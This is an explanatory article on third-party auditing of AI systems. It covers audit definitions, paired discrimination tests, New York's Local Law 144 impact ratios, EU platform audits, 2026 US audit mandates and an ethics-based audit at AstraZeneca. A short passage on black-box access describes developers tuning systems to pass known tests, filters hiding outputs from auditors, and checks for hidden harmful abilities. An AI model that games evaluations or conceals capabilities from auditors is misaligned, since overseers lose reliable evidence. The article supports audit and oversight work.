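# Third-Party Audits of AI Systems: Community-Based and Ethics-Based Methods

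## What a third-party audit is and what an ecosystem audit examines

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an independent assessment of how well the system, or the organisation responsible for it, meets stated expectations. Its purpose is to let others hold that organisation to account. Universities, newspapers, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups audit systems such as hiring software, welfare algorithms, social media feeds and chatbots. In a third-party audit, the auditor neither built the system nor buys it. Many audits examine only the software, but an ecosystem audit also examines the people, institutions and working practices around it.

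People use the word "audit" loosely, and this causes practical problems. Miranda Bogen, who started an AI governance lab at a civil society organisation, warned in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) that even when a law requires an audit and a company provides something it calls one, the only result may be false confidence.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a review of audit practice inside and outside universities, gives a broad but careful definition of an audit: any independent assessment that evaluates an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its open or tacit aim. Independence requires the auditor to be operationally separate from the engineers who made the system, though a separate team in the same company qualifies. The target must be something concrete, so a study of a toy model that researchers trained for the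 purpose does not count, but a test of a stand-in for a real product sometimes does. For example, one investigation of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source image software underneath it. Articulated expectations mean that somebody has said what the system ought to do. The aim of accountability excludes much academic work on fairness, which measures a property in the abstract and leads to no judgement about any product. This condition is the hardest to apply, since a reader often has to guess at a tacit aim.

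An audit that meets the definition does not necessarily lead to change. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) treats an audit as a source of information that other people must still understand and act on.

### Where the method comes from

AI auditing descends from field tests of racial discrimination in the United States. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces these to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers ran "community self-surveys" in which residents did the interviewing. Civil rights law did not yet protect them, so they relied on information and persuasion. In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large paired tests, which community groups helped carry out. Two testers, matched as closely as possible except for race, asked about the same home, and researchers compared how the seller or landlord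 treated them. Researchers later replaced many of the testers with written applications. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each, varied the applicants' names to suggest race, and found that employers called back fewer of the applicants with Black-sounding names. This method gave researchers tighter control and larger samples, but it also let two or three academics run a study alone, and the communities that had helped design earlier studies were mostly no longer involved.

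*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) applied the idea to internet platforms. It opens with SABRE, an airline booking system whose owner, American Airlines, had arranged the search results to favour its own flights. The airline's president told Congress that this favourable placement was the competitive reason for building the system, and in 1984 regulators ordered booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria. The paper outlines five ways to examine a platform: read its code, collect what ordinary users see, send it automated requests, run sock puppets (accounts that imitate a certain kind of user), or recruit real people as testers. It also notes that housing tests in the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was across a market, so no single landlord mattered much, whereas a platform audit usually examines one powerful company. A platform audit therefore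 resembles investigative reporting more than a survey, and the auditor should expect organised opposition.

### The four stages

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages. In the first, harms discovery, the auditor decides which organisation to examine, which people it may be hurting and how. Those people may bring leads to the auditor, as when readers send tips to a newsroom, or the auditor may search for harms. In the second stage, the auditor sets the standard. This can be loose, such as a published list of AI principles, or strict, such as the "four-fifths rule" in American hiring, under which the selection rate for any group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group.

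The third stage, performance analysis, is what most people think of as an audit. The auditor gathers evidence about what the system does and compares it with the standard, using statistics, interviews or both. The fourth stage is communication and advocacy. Someone has to present the result to the auditee, a regulator, the public or a company's own lawyers and engineers in a form they can use, and perhaps press them for a remedy.

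Not every audit goes through all four stages. When an auditor works to a statute, the law has largely settled the first two in advance, and a hired firm may hand over its report and leave the rest to the client. These omissions matter. Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's effect depends more on the choice of target, harm and goal than on the fine detail of measurement, where academic auditors put most of their effort.

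Audits can take place before a system is released, during rounds of redesign, or once it is in wide use. Outsiders can usually audit a system only at that last stage. As Diakopoulos notes, an external auditor needs an invitation or legal power to examine an unreleased system.

### Who counts as a third party

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the conventional way of classifying audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner (typically a customer) or someone the partner hires examines them. For example, a city might test face recognition software as a condition of purchase. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the audit examines the products, usually against standards set beforehand.

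Sources disagree about whether a consultant hired by the developer is a third party. In 2018 Facebook hired Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit, to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues give this as an example of a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would call it second-party, because it puts all of the developer's contractors in that class, including the big accountancy firms, and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. In *AI auditing*, Birhane and colleagues also classify auditors by contract, calling those who have one with the auditee internal and those who don't external. By that definition, even the "independent auditors" that large platforms must hire under the European Union's Digital Services Act are internal. Raji is an author of both *Outsider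 Oversight* and *AI auditing*, so the two papers hardly represent rival camps.

The disagreement arises because two questions get mixed up. The first is whether the auditor has a stake in the product as its maker or customer, which the consultant does not. The second is whether the auditor depends on the auditee, given who chose the auditor, who pays, and who can suppress the findings. The consultant may depend on the auditee in this sense. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that some readers might consider a hired consultant a "third party" but not "external", because of the payment, and they recommend describing the actual arrangement. Their advice seems right. "Third party" is a serviceable label for an auditor who neither built the system nor buys it, as long as one also says who paid.

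Journalists, academics and campaigners also investigate AI systems, with no contract and often no cooperation from the auditee. Birhane and colleagues count these investigations as audits. Raji and colleagues observe that convention does not count them, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) excludes them on principle, because it requires an audit to have formal access to the system and to end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, on which others can act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, likewise requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". By contrast, the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, in an interview for Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), describes an AI audit as a way to learn how a system works without access to its internals.

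The narrow usage has precedent. Raji and colleagues looked at audit systems in fields from finance to health care, and auditors in all of them had some way to access confidential material. But the narrow usage would exclude ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a criminal risk score, which Birhane and colleagues regard as a founding work of the field. The broad usage better fits what AI auditors have done so far, but readers can't tell from the word "audit" alone how much the auditor saw.

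Bogen avoids the sorting problem by treating independence as a scale. The people who built the system are at the low end, separate internal teams and contractors with publishing limits are in the middle, and adversarial outsiders with no contract are at the high end. Credibility tends to rise with independence, while access falls. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) describes the same trade-off for online platforms, where an outside auditor may have only public data, while a company's own staff have the documents but cannot settle doubts about their independence.

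### Data, products and ecosystems

Auditors can also differ in what they examine. Birhane and colleagues separate three kinds of target. A data audit examines a dataset that developers use to train or test models, such as the photograph collection ImageNet. A model or product audit examines an algorithm, a trained model or a finished service, such as the model that the American tax authority uses to select returns for inspection, or comment moderation on YouTube. Birhane and colleagues group these together because the methods for auditing them are similar.

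They identified their third class, the ecosystem audit, only while sorting the literature. It examines the communities and the social and technical surroundings that a system affects or depends on. Their main example is a series of workshops on child-welfare algorithms with affected families and front-line workers. Other studies examine police use of face recognition, the environmental costs of AI, or the labour along its supply chain.

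The limits of older discrimination tests are part of the case for auditing more than the model. A résumé test observes only the employer's decision to call back. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a hundred such studies of hiring, in which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 found a good deal of further discrimination after the callback. Similarly, an audit of a screening algorithm alone cannot show what a recruiter does with the list, and an audit of a court's risk score cannot show whether judges follow it. Vecchione and colleagues point to research in which judges followed such scores inconsistently, which could bring back the bias the scores were meant to remove.

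How people set up a system also matters. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs. Amazon objected that the testers had used a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, when the company recommended 99 per cent for public safety work. The ACLU replied that 80 per cent was the default setting. An auditor examining only the model would treat this as a dispute about test conditions, but an ecosystem auditor would try to find out which threshold police departments use and who, if anyone, told them to change the default. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls ignoring such matters an "abstraction error", meaning that a conclusion about overall risk is drawn from one component in isolation. The audits it proposes cover a developer's culture and governance, but not the firms that only use the developer's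 models.

Birhane and colleagues find that the methods of ecosystem audits are more diffuse and less precise than those of narrower work. They also find that audits achieve more when they name a specific target and make a specific demand. An ecosystem audit that spreads blame over the whole system gives no single person or organization a reason to act.

### What the auditor can see

Black-box access lets an auditor give a system inputs and see its outputs, but nothing more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. Querying a system yields concrete evidence about that specific system, lets the auditor test situations that have not yet arisen, and works whatever the system's internal design. It is also easy to repeat, unlike questioning a human decision-maker. The paper even claims that the results are guaranteed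 to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give reasons to doubt that. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thought of. A developer who knows the test can change the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. A filter may also block bad outputs before the auditor sees them, and an auditor testing from outside can't distinguish the filter's effect from the model's own behavior. The two positions are closer than they look, because an observed output is good evidence about how that version of the system handles that input, but weak evidence about other inputs or versions.

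Casper and colleagues distinguish several further kinds of access. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model itself, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and retrain it slightly to check whether it has hidden harmful abilities. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. "Inside access" is a convenient name for everything beyond the black box that the auditee controls, including its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists dozens of such items, including board minutes, organisation charts, interviews with employees, attendance at meetings and user complaints.

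The items at the end of that list may be more useful to an ecosystem audit than the model's weights. Some of the most important evidence is also outside the auditee's control, because rejected applicants or benefit claimants can tell an auditor what happened to them even if the company refuses to show its code.

### Compliance, ethics-based and community-based audits

A compliance audit assesses compliance with a law, regulation or formal standard, while an ethics-based audit uses ethical principles that go beyond what the law requires. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) proposes ethics-based auditing as a way for organisations to validate the claims they make about their automated systems. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) defines it as a structured process that checks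 an entity's past or present behaviour for consistency with moral principles or norms. Under this definition, an auditor can examine a company as well as a piece of software.

In a community-based audit, people affected by the system help choose the question, gather the evidence or interpret it. If they direct the work, the audit is community-led. One argument for involving them is that people the system doesn't affect tend to ask different questions. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose makers naturally focus on the police officers who use it, while residents of the policed streets may want something else from it. An older argument, from a 1951 manual for self-surveys quoted by Vecchione and colleagues, is that people find knowledge more authentic when they obtain it themselves, and so are more likely to act on it.

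| | Compliance audit | Ethics-based audit | Community-based audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | The legislator, regulator or standards body that wrote the rule | The organisation that adopted the principles, or its auditor | Affected people, often with researchers or advocates |
| Yardstick | A law, regulation or formal standard | Ethical principles beyond legal duty | What affected people expect of the system, sometimes including their legal rights |
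| Usual scope | Properties that the rule names | One system, or how an organisation develops and governs its systems | The system's effects on people and the institution that uses it |
| Usual evidence | Documents, required tests and statistics | Documents, interviews with staff, expert judgement | Interviews, workshops, records that people donate, tests by users |
| Who receives the result | The auditee and the regulator, sometimes the public | The auditee's management, sometimes the public | The community, then the auditee, officials or the press |
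| What counts as success | A reliable finding that the auditee does or does not comply | The auditee finds and closes a gap between principle and practice | The community gets a change it wanted, or evidence it can use |

Real audits mix these three kinds. The first two differ in the standard they apply, while the third differs in who takes part, so a community can choose a legal standard. The housing tests of the 1970s had a federal sponsor and community partners, and they became a tool for enforcing civil rights statutes. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm that Birhane and colleagues discuss, checks systems against the law on behalf of groups such as content moderators and gig workers.

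To illustrate the differences, suppose a supermarket chain buys a program to score applicants for warehouse jobs. Applicants fill in a form about their experience and the shifts they can work, the program ranks them, and recruiters see the ranking.

A city law requires the chain to commission a yearly check for differences in selection by sex and race. The chain pays an outside firm to calculate the required figures from a year of records, using the statute's definitions. The firm finds the figures within the legal limit, so the tool passes. The firm does not examine the question about shifts, because the statute does not cover it.

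The chain has also published principles, including a promise that a person will decide on every application. Its board pays a second firm to check whether the chain keeps this promise. The auditors read the purchase contract and the training material, interview recruiters, and sit beside them for an afternoon. They find that the recruiters never scroll past the first screen, so the program is making the decision for most applicants. No law forbids this, but the auditors tell the board to either change the procedure or withdraw the promise.

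Meanwhile, staff at a neighbourhood advice centre have noticed that single parents keep getting rejections within minutes of applying. With a small grant from a charity, the centre brings some of them together, and the group decides for itself to investigate what happens to people who cannot work nights. They pool their rejection emails and compare their answers. A few run a small paired test by applying again with only the answer about shifts changed, and this time they get interviews. The group takes its findings to the chain and the city council and asks the chain to drop the question from the score.

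All three audits could be right about the same program. The legal figures compare women with men, and most of the women who applied can work nights, so the parents' problem does not show up in the average. The parents cannot say how many others the shift question has excluded, because they are a small group who came forward after something went wrong. The first firm has the records needed to find out, but it would need a reason to look. The council could give it one by adding the shift question to the law.

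## Compliance audits: document checks and required statistics

In a compliance audit, the auditor splits the written rule into separate requirements, collects the document or figure needed to check each one, and reports whether the auditee meets it. Some requirements, such as posting a notice, need only a document check, while others need a calculation. New York City's Local Law 144, which concerns software that screens job applicants, has both kinds of requirement.

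### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening people for a job or promotion in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Candidates who live in the city must also get ten business days' notice that the tool will be used. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, after two delays.

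Under the rule that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023, the law covers hiring software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer who gives the software's score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit, but would need one for the same product if it gave the score slightly more weight.

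The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer can still pay for the audit. The employer posts a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The city keeps no central register of these summaries. The fine is up to $500 for a first breach and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate breach.

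### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

The auditor calculates the measure for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. The city's rule includes a sample table with 14 of these combinations, and three of its rows show how the measure works.

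| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

White men have the highest rate, so every other group's rate is divided by theirs. For Black men, 42.0 divided by 52.2 gives 0.81. If the tool had selected one more Black man, the ratio would still round to 0.81.

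The last row covers only 17 women, so a single selection changes their ratio substantially. With one more of them selected, it would be 0.90, and with one fewer it would be 0.68. A conventional 95 per cent confidence interval for their selection rate runs from about 22 to 64 per cent, which corresponds to ratios from about 0.4 to 1.2. The sample is too small to show whether the tool treats these women much worse than white men or somewhat better.

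The city lets the auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason, the number of applicants and their selection rate. In the sample table, this exception would cover three groups, all Native American, Alaska Native or Pacific Islander. It avoids publishing a misleading number, but it also gives the groups with the fewest applicants the least protection from the audit.

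For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, and compares those shares in the same way. The city's example is a tool that scores "culture fit". Twelve of 16 Hispanic men (75%) score above the median, against three of 12 Asian women (25%), so the women's ratio is 0.33. The men's rate is the denominator for every group in the table, so if these 16 men scored unusually well by chance, every other group's ratio would fall.

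### Four-fifths, and no pass mark

The four-fifths rule sets a benchmark of 0.8 for the impact ratio. Federal guidelines generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may have a lawful justification for a ratio below 0.8, and a higher ratio does not rule out a violation.

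Local Law 144 sets no threshold. The employer with the "culture fit" tool would have to publish its 0.33, but this law would then allow it to keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies enforce them. The city relied on job seekers to see the figures and avoid the worst employers, who would then look for fairer software. Illinois regulates hiring more directly. Amendments to its Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

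### What happened after the law took effect

Public scrutiny depends on employers publishing their audits, and few did. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers about five months after New York City's Local Law 144 took effect. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The study does not establish mass lawbreaking. An employer for which the students found no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might be waiting for an auditor, might have put the report somewhere the students didn't look, or might have an audit that it prefers to hide. Nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart, and the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's view that it is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which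 researchers can count the employers who comply openly but not those who break the law.

They also suggest why an employer might not publish a bad result. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a missing audit comes to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio well below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. If employers do reason this way, the published audits will look better than the unpublished ones. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, which would fit this explanation, but we would also expect that result if most tools are fair by this measure.

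*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, examines the law from the auditors' side. It draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023 and concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. Vendors usually run the software, but the law puts no duty on them, mainly because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere. The interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues also blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Their account is informed but not neutral, since some of them had submitted comments while the city was drafting the rule, and not every auditor they approached agreed to talk.

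The New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) summarises the findings. City officials had found one case of non-compliance in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same 32. The city relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and will, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

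These 32 audits came from employers who had published something. The Comptroller's staff checked those audits for problems, but a document check could not assess the employers in null compliance, who had published nothing to check.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires compliance audits of a company's conduct rather than of a single tool. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU must undergo an independent audit at least once a year at their own expense. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) dates the start of this requirement to 2024. The auditor checks whether the company follows any codes of conduct it has joined and meets its obligations under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to society. The auditor's opinion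 must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

Article 37 therefore requires a verdict, unlike Local Law 144, but it prescribes no common statistic. Any auditor can calculate an impact ratio from the same records and get the same answer, whereas two competent auditors could disagree about whether a video platform has done enough to reduce the risks to public debate.

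*Addressing the regulatory gap* also warns that platforms could use their market power over the firms that audit them. It proposes that researchers, journalists and civil society groups examine the same platforms independently. The Digital Services Act partly supports this by giving approved researchers access to platform data, and outside researchers have also tested TikTok's advertising to minors. The EU's AI Act provides no equivalent access, and for many high-risk systems it relies on the developer's own assessment before release.

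### The audit mandates of 2026

In July 2026, Illinois became the first U.S. state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already had laws about "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that laws of this kind generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose what they find. No independent party has to check these disclosures.

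From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

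LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill, describes a requirement that large developers write, publish and annually update a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A shorter summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, describes the audit as a check on compliance with that framework, with a summary and a redacted report published within 30 days. If so, the developer writes much of the standard it is audited against, which is unusual. A developer that promises "appropriate" testing is harder to fail than one that promises a specific test before each release, because the auditor has a less definite promise to check.

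California and Virginia addressed who may audit AI systems. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on some of the bills, describes two California measures. One has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors. The other creates a public register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's legislature asked a commission to recommend a licensing scheme.

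The main federal development was a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there is a standard to audit against.

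Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not specify who is qualified to make the assessments or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the commitments that Stan lists do not define an auditor. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a nonbinding congressional discussion draft from June 2026, has a subtitle on independent verification.

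### Comparable, repeatable, enforceable?

Supporters of compliance audits can point to advantages over looser methods. When every auditor applies the same formula, readers can compare employers, and later auditors can repeat the work. A regulator can also penalize a missing document without proving that anyone was harmed. The arithmetic is simple enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm built to run New York's required tests. Auditors of frontier models have no such settled measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

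Gerchick and colleagues tested how far these advantages hold in New York by collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. The audits were hard to compare. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit. In 16 per cent of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one generated the scores with a random number function. The highest rate is the denominator, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

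Missing data was a bigger problem, because the sex or race of some applicants was unknown in 83 per cent of the audits, and the calculation leaves those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change a group's selection rate. Suppose the tool selected *s* of the group's *a* known applicants, and the background of *x* other applicants is unknown. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between *s*/(*a* + *x*), if the tool rejected all *x*, and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*), if it selected them all.

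In a note to the city's sample table, 250 people are listed as having an unknown sex or race. For Black men, the formula gives a rate between 95/476 and 345/476. Dividing by the white men's rate gives an impact ratio between 0.38 and 1.39, compared with 0.81 in the table. This range assumes that all 250 were Black men, which is far-fetched. If Black men made up the same share of the unknown applicants as of the known ones, there would be about 22 of them, and the range would narrow to between 0.73 and 0.90, which still includes values below the 0.8 benchmark. Across the real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the extreme assumption and 28 per cent on the milder one.

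As published, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* reports that 96 per cent of individual ratios were above that level. The two figures are compatible because a full audit in the city's format has 23 ratios, so one low ratio in 25 is enough to affect many audits. Some of the low ratios will be due to chance in small groups, like the 17 women, and others will reflect real differences.

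Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 yearly reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Some employers or auditors had also replaced the old report with the new one, which removed the record needed to compare them.

Better drafting could fix most of these faults by adding a register, a standard format and a clear rule about missing data. A more fundamental objection is that a compliance audit misses whatever the rule does not name. New York's audits need not cover age, disability or pregnancy. For scoring tools, they also need not cover the cut-off the employer actually uses. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* by Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argues that the median test cannot reliably detect bias, partly for this reason. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, 50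 of each score above the median, and the employer interviews only the top 20. If 16 of those 20 are men, the published ratio is a perfect 1.00, but the ratio for getting an interview is 0.25.

Lawmakers can respond by specifying more in the rules, which would work well for the cut-off. It works less well for the missing groups because each new category divides the applicants again. Splitting the 14 combinations in the city's table by age (under or over 40) and by disability would make 56 groups with an average of 46 people each. That average is below the 2 per cent threshold, so an auditor could leave out the ratio for a typical group. Requiring separate tables for age and disability would avoid this, but those tables would not show how the tool treats older disabled women.

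Some gaps have no obvious statistic that would fill them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the city never specified whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision around it. Such gaps can lead to the false confidence that Bogen warned about. Gerchick and colleagues cite a vendor's statement that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Critics call this audit washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look more trustworthy than the evidence allows.

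An auditor can do more than Local Law 144 requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* turns the law into audit criteria that cover the required statistics, how the organisation governs the tool, and how it assesses the tool's risks. The framework adds the last two on the ground that mathematics alone does not capture the effects of bias. The city requires neither, so an employer can avoid both by hiring a firm that only calculates the ratios.

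## Audits of an organisation against ethical principles

Ethics-based audits check whether an organisation keeps its public promises about its software. An employer can pass New York's audit and still break such promises. In the theory Mökander and colleagues set out in 2021, an organisation chooses its principles before the audit. It can write its own or adopt those of a public body such as the OECD, an intergovernmental group of mostly rich countries. Most published sets can be summarised as five principles: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, be just, and be able to explain what the system does.

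Under this theory, management remains responsible for making its systems ethical. The auditor has the more limited job of verifying what management claims about those systems and checking that the records would let a regulator, or a person harmed by a decision, find out how it was made. The auditor can be a separate team in the same company, as Birhane and colleagues also accept, so not every ethics-based audit is a third-party audit. Much of the expected benefit is indirect, since developers and managers who have to document and defend their choices should think harder about them.

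A full procedure combines a functionality audit, which examines the reasons behind the system's decisions, a code audit, which reviews the source code, and an impact audit, which investigates how the outputs affect people, how severely and how often. In the warehouse jobs example, a functionality auditor would ask why the program scores willingness to work nights. A code auditor would check how much weight that answer carries, and an impact auditor would find out whom it had excluded. Mökander and colleagues want all three because serious failures usually come from what designers instruct a system to do, and seldom from programming errors. A code audit alone would not detect a bad instruction that the program carries out correctly.

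They also give seven criteria for a good procedure. It should be continuous, holistic (treating the system as part of the organisation around it), traceable (recording decisions so others can follow them up), accountable (linking misconduct to proportionate sanctions), strategic (tying the principles to company policy and incentives) and dialectic (having auditor and auditee work out the right questions together), and it should drive redesign. They call these aspirations and doubt that any audit will meet them all.

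The dialectic criterion can conflict with independence, since an auditor who has helped a client develop the method may find it hard to fail that client. Mökander and colleagues suggest revoking the licences of both the auditor and the system's owner when an audited system fails, but few places issue such licences.

### Constraints on the method

Some of the constraints Mökander and colleagues list are conceptual. "Fairness" has at least six definitions in the literature they reviewed, and some of these are incompatible. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants gives every qualified person the same chance, which is one definition of fairness. But it selects men at twice the rate of women, which violates another definition that requires equal selection rates. To fill the same 90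 places with equal numbers of men and women, the tool would have to reject at least 15 qualified men and accept at least 15 unqualified women. An auditor cannot say whether the company kept a promise to be "fair" until somebody chooses between the definitions, and the audit provides no basis for that choice.

Other obstacles are technical or economic. Developers update software so often that the version an auditor examined may soon be replaced, and a system that learns from new data can behave differently in use than it did in testing. Audits cost small companies proportionally more, and an auditee may cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that changed its cars' emissions during tests. Companies also know more about their systems than auditors or officials do, and can use that advantage to argue for weaker standards.

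The institutional constraints may be the most serious. Nobody has settled who should audit whom, and an auditor can do little without legal powers or the owner's cooperation. Mökander and colleagues conclude that an audit is only as good as the institution behind it, and they favour a public regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

### The audit at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi followed an ethics-based audit from inside AstraZeneca, a drug company with some 76,000 employees. In November 2020 its board published principles for data and AI, which commit the company to systems that are private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". The company then wrote a compliance document that broke the principles into more concrete requirements, compiled an online playbook for developers, set up an internal advice service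 and a board to review high-risk uses, and commissioned an audit.

For 12 months the researchers sat in on online meetings in which staff prepared for the audit or answered the auditors' questions. They also read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours at a time.

The audit took place in the last quarter of 2021. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it, and an outside firm hired by the company carried it out. The auditors reviewed how the company as a whole governed AI, then looked in depth at selected projects that developed or used it. They interviewed decision-makers and reviewed samples of documentation. They did not read source code, examine datasets or test any system's outputs, and one employee said it was unclear what the exercise had to do with AI. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, roughly one person's working year. The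 results were for decision-makers inside the company. Mökander and Floridi describe how the audit went but do not report how closely the auditors thought AstraZeneca had followed its principles.

Before anyone could check AstraZeneca's AI projects, the company had to decide which projects counted as AI. The internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to long-established methods. One manager insisted that the team did only large-scale statistics, not AI. AstraZeneca stopped looking for a definition and listed examples instead. The rules cover an automated test that sorts patients into different arms of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis.

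Developers could apply the examples to their own work, but the approach made it hard to compile an inventory of the company's AI systems. Without one, the auditors depended on the business to choose the projects for in-depth review. This is a serious weakness because auditors can infer little about the other projects from a sample the auditee chose. A manager with a troubled project also had an obvious reason not to offer it, although Mökander and Floridi report no case of this.

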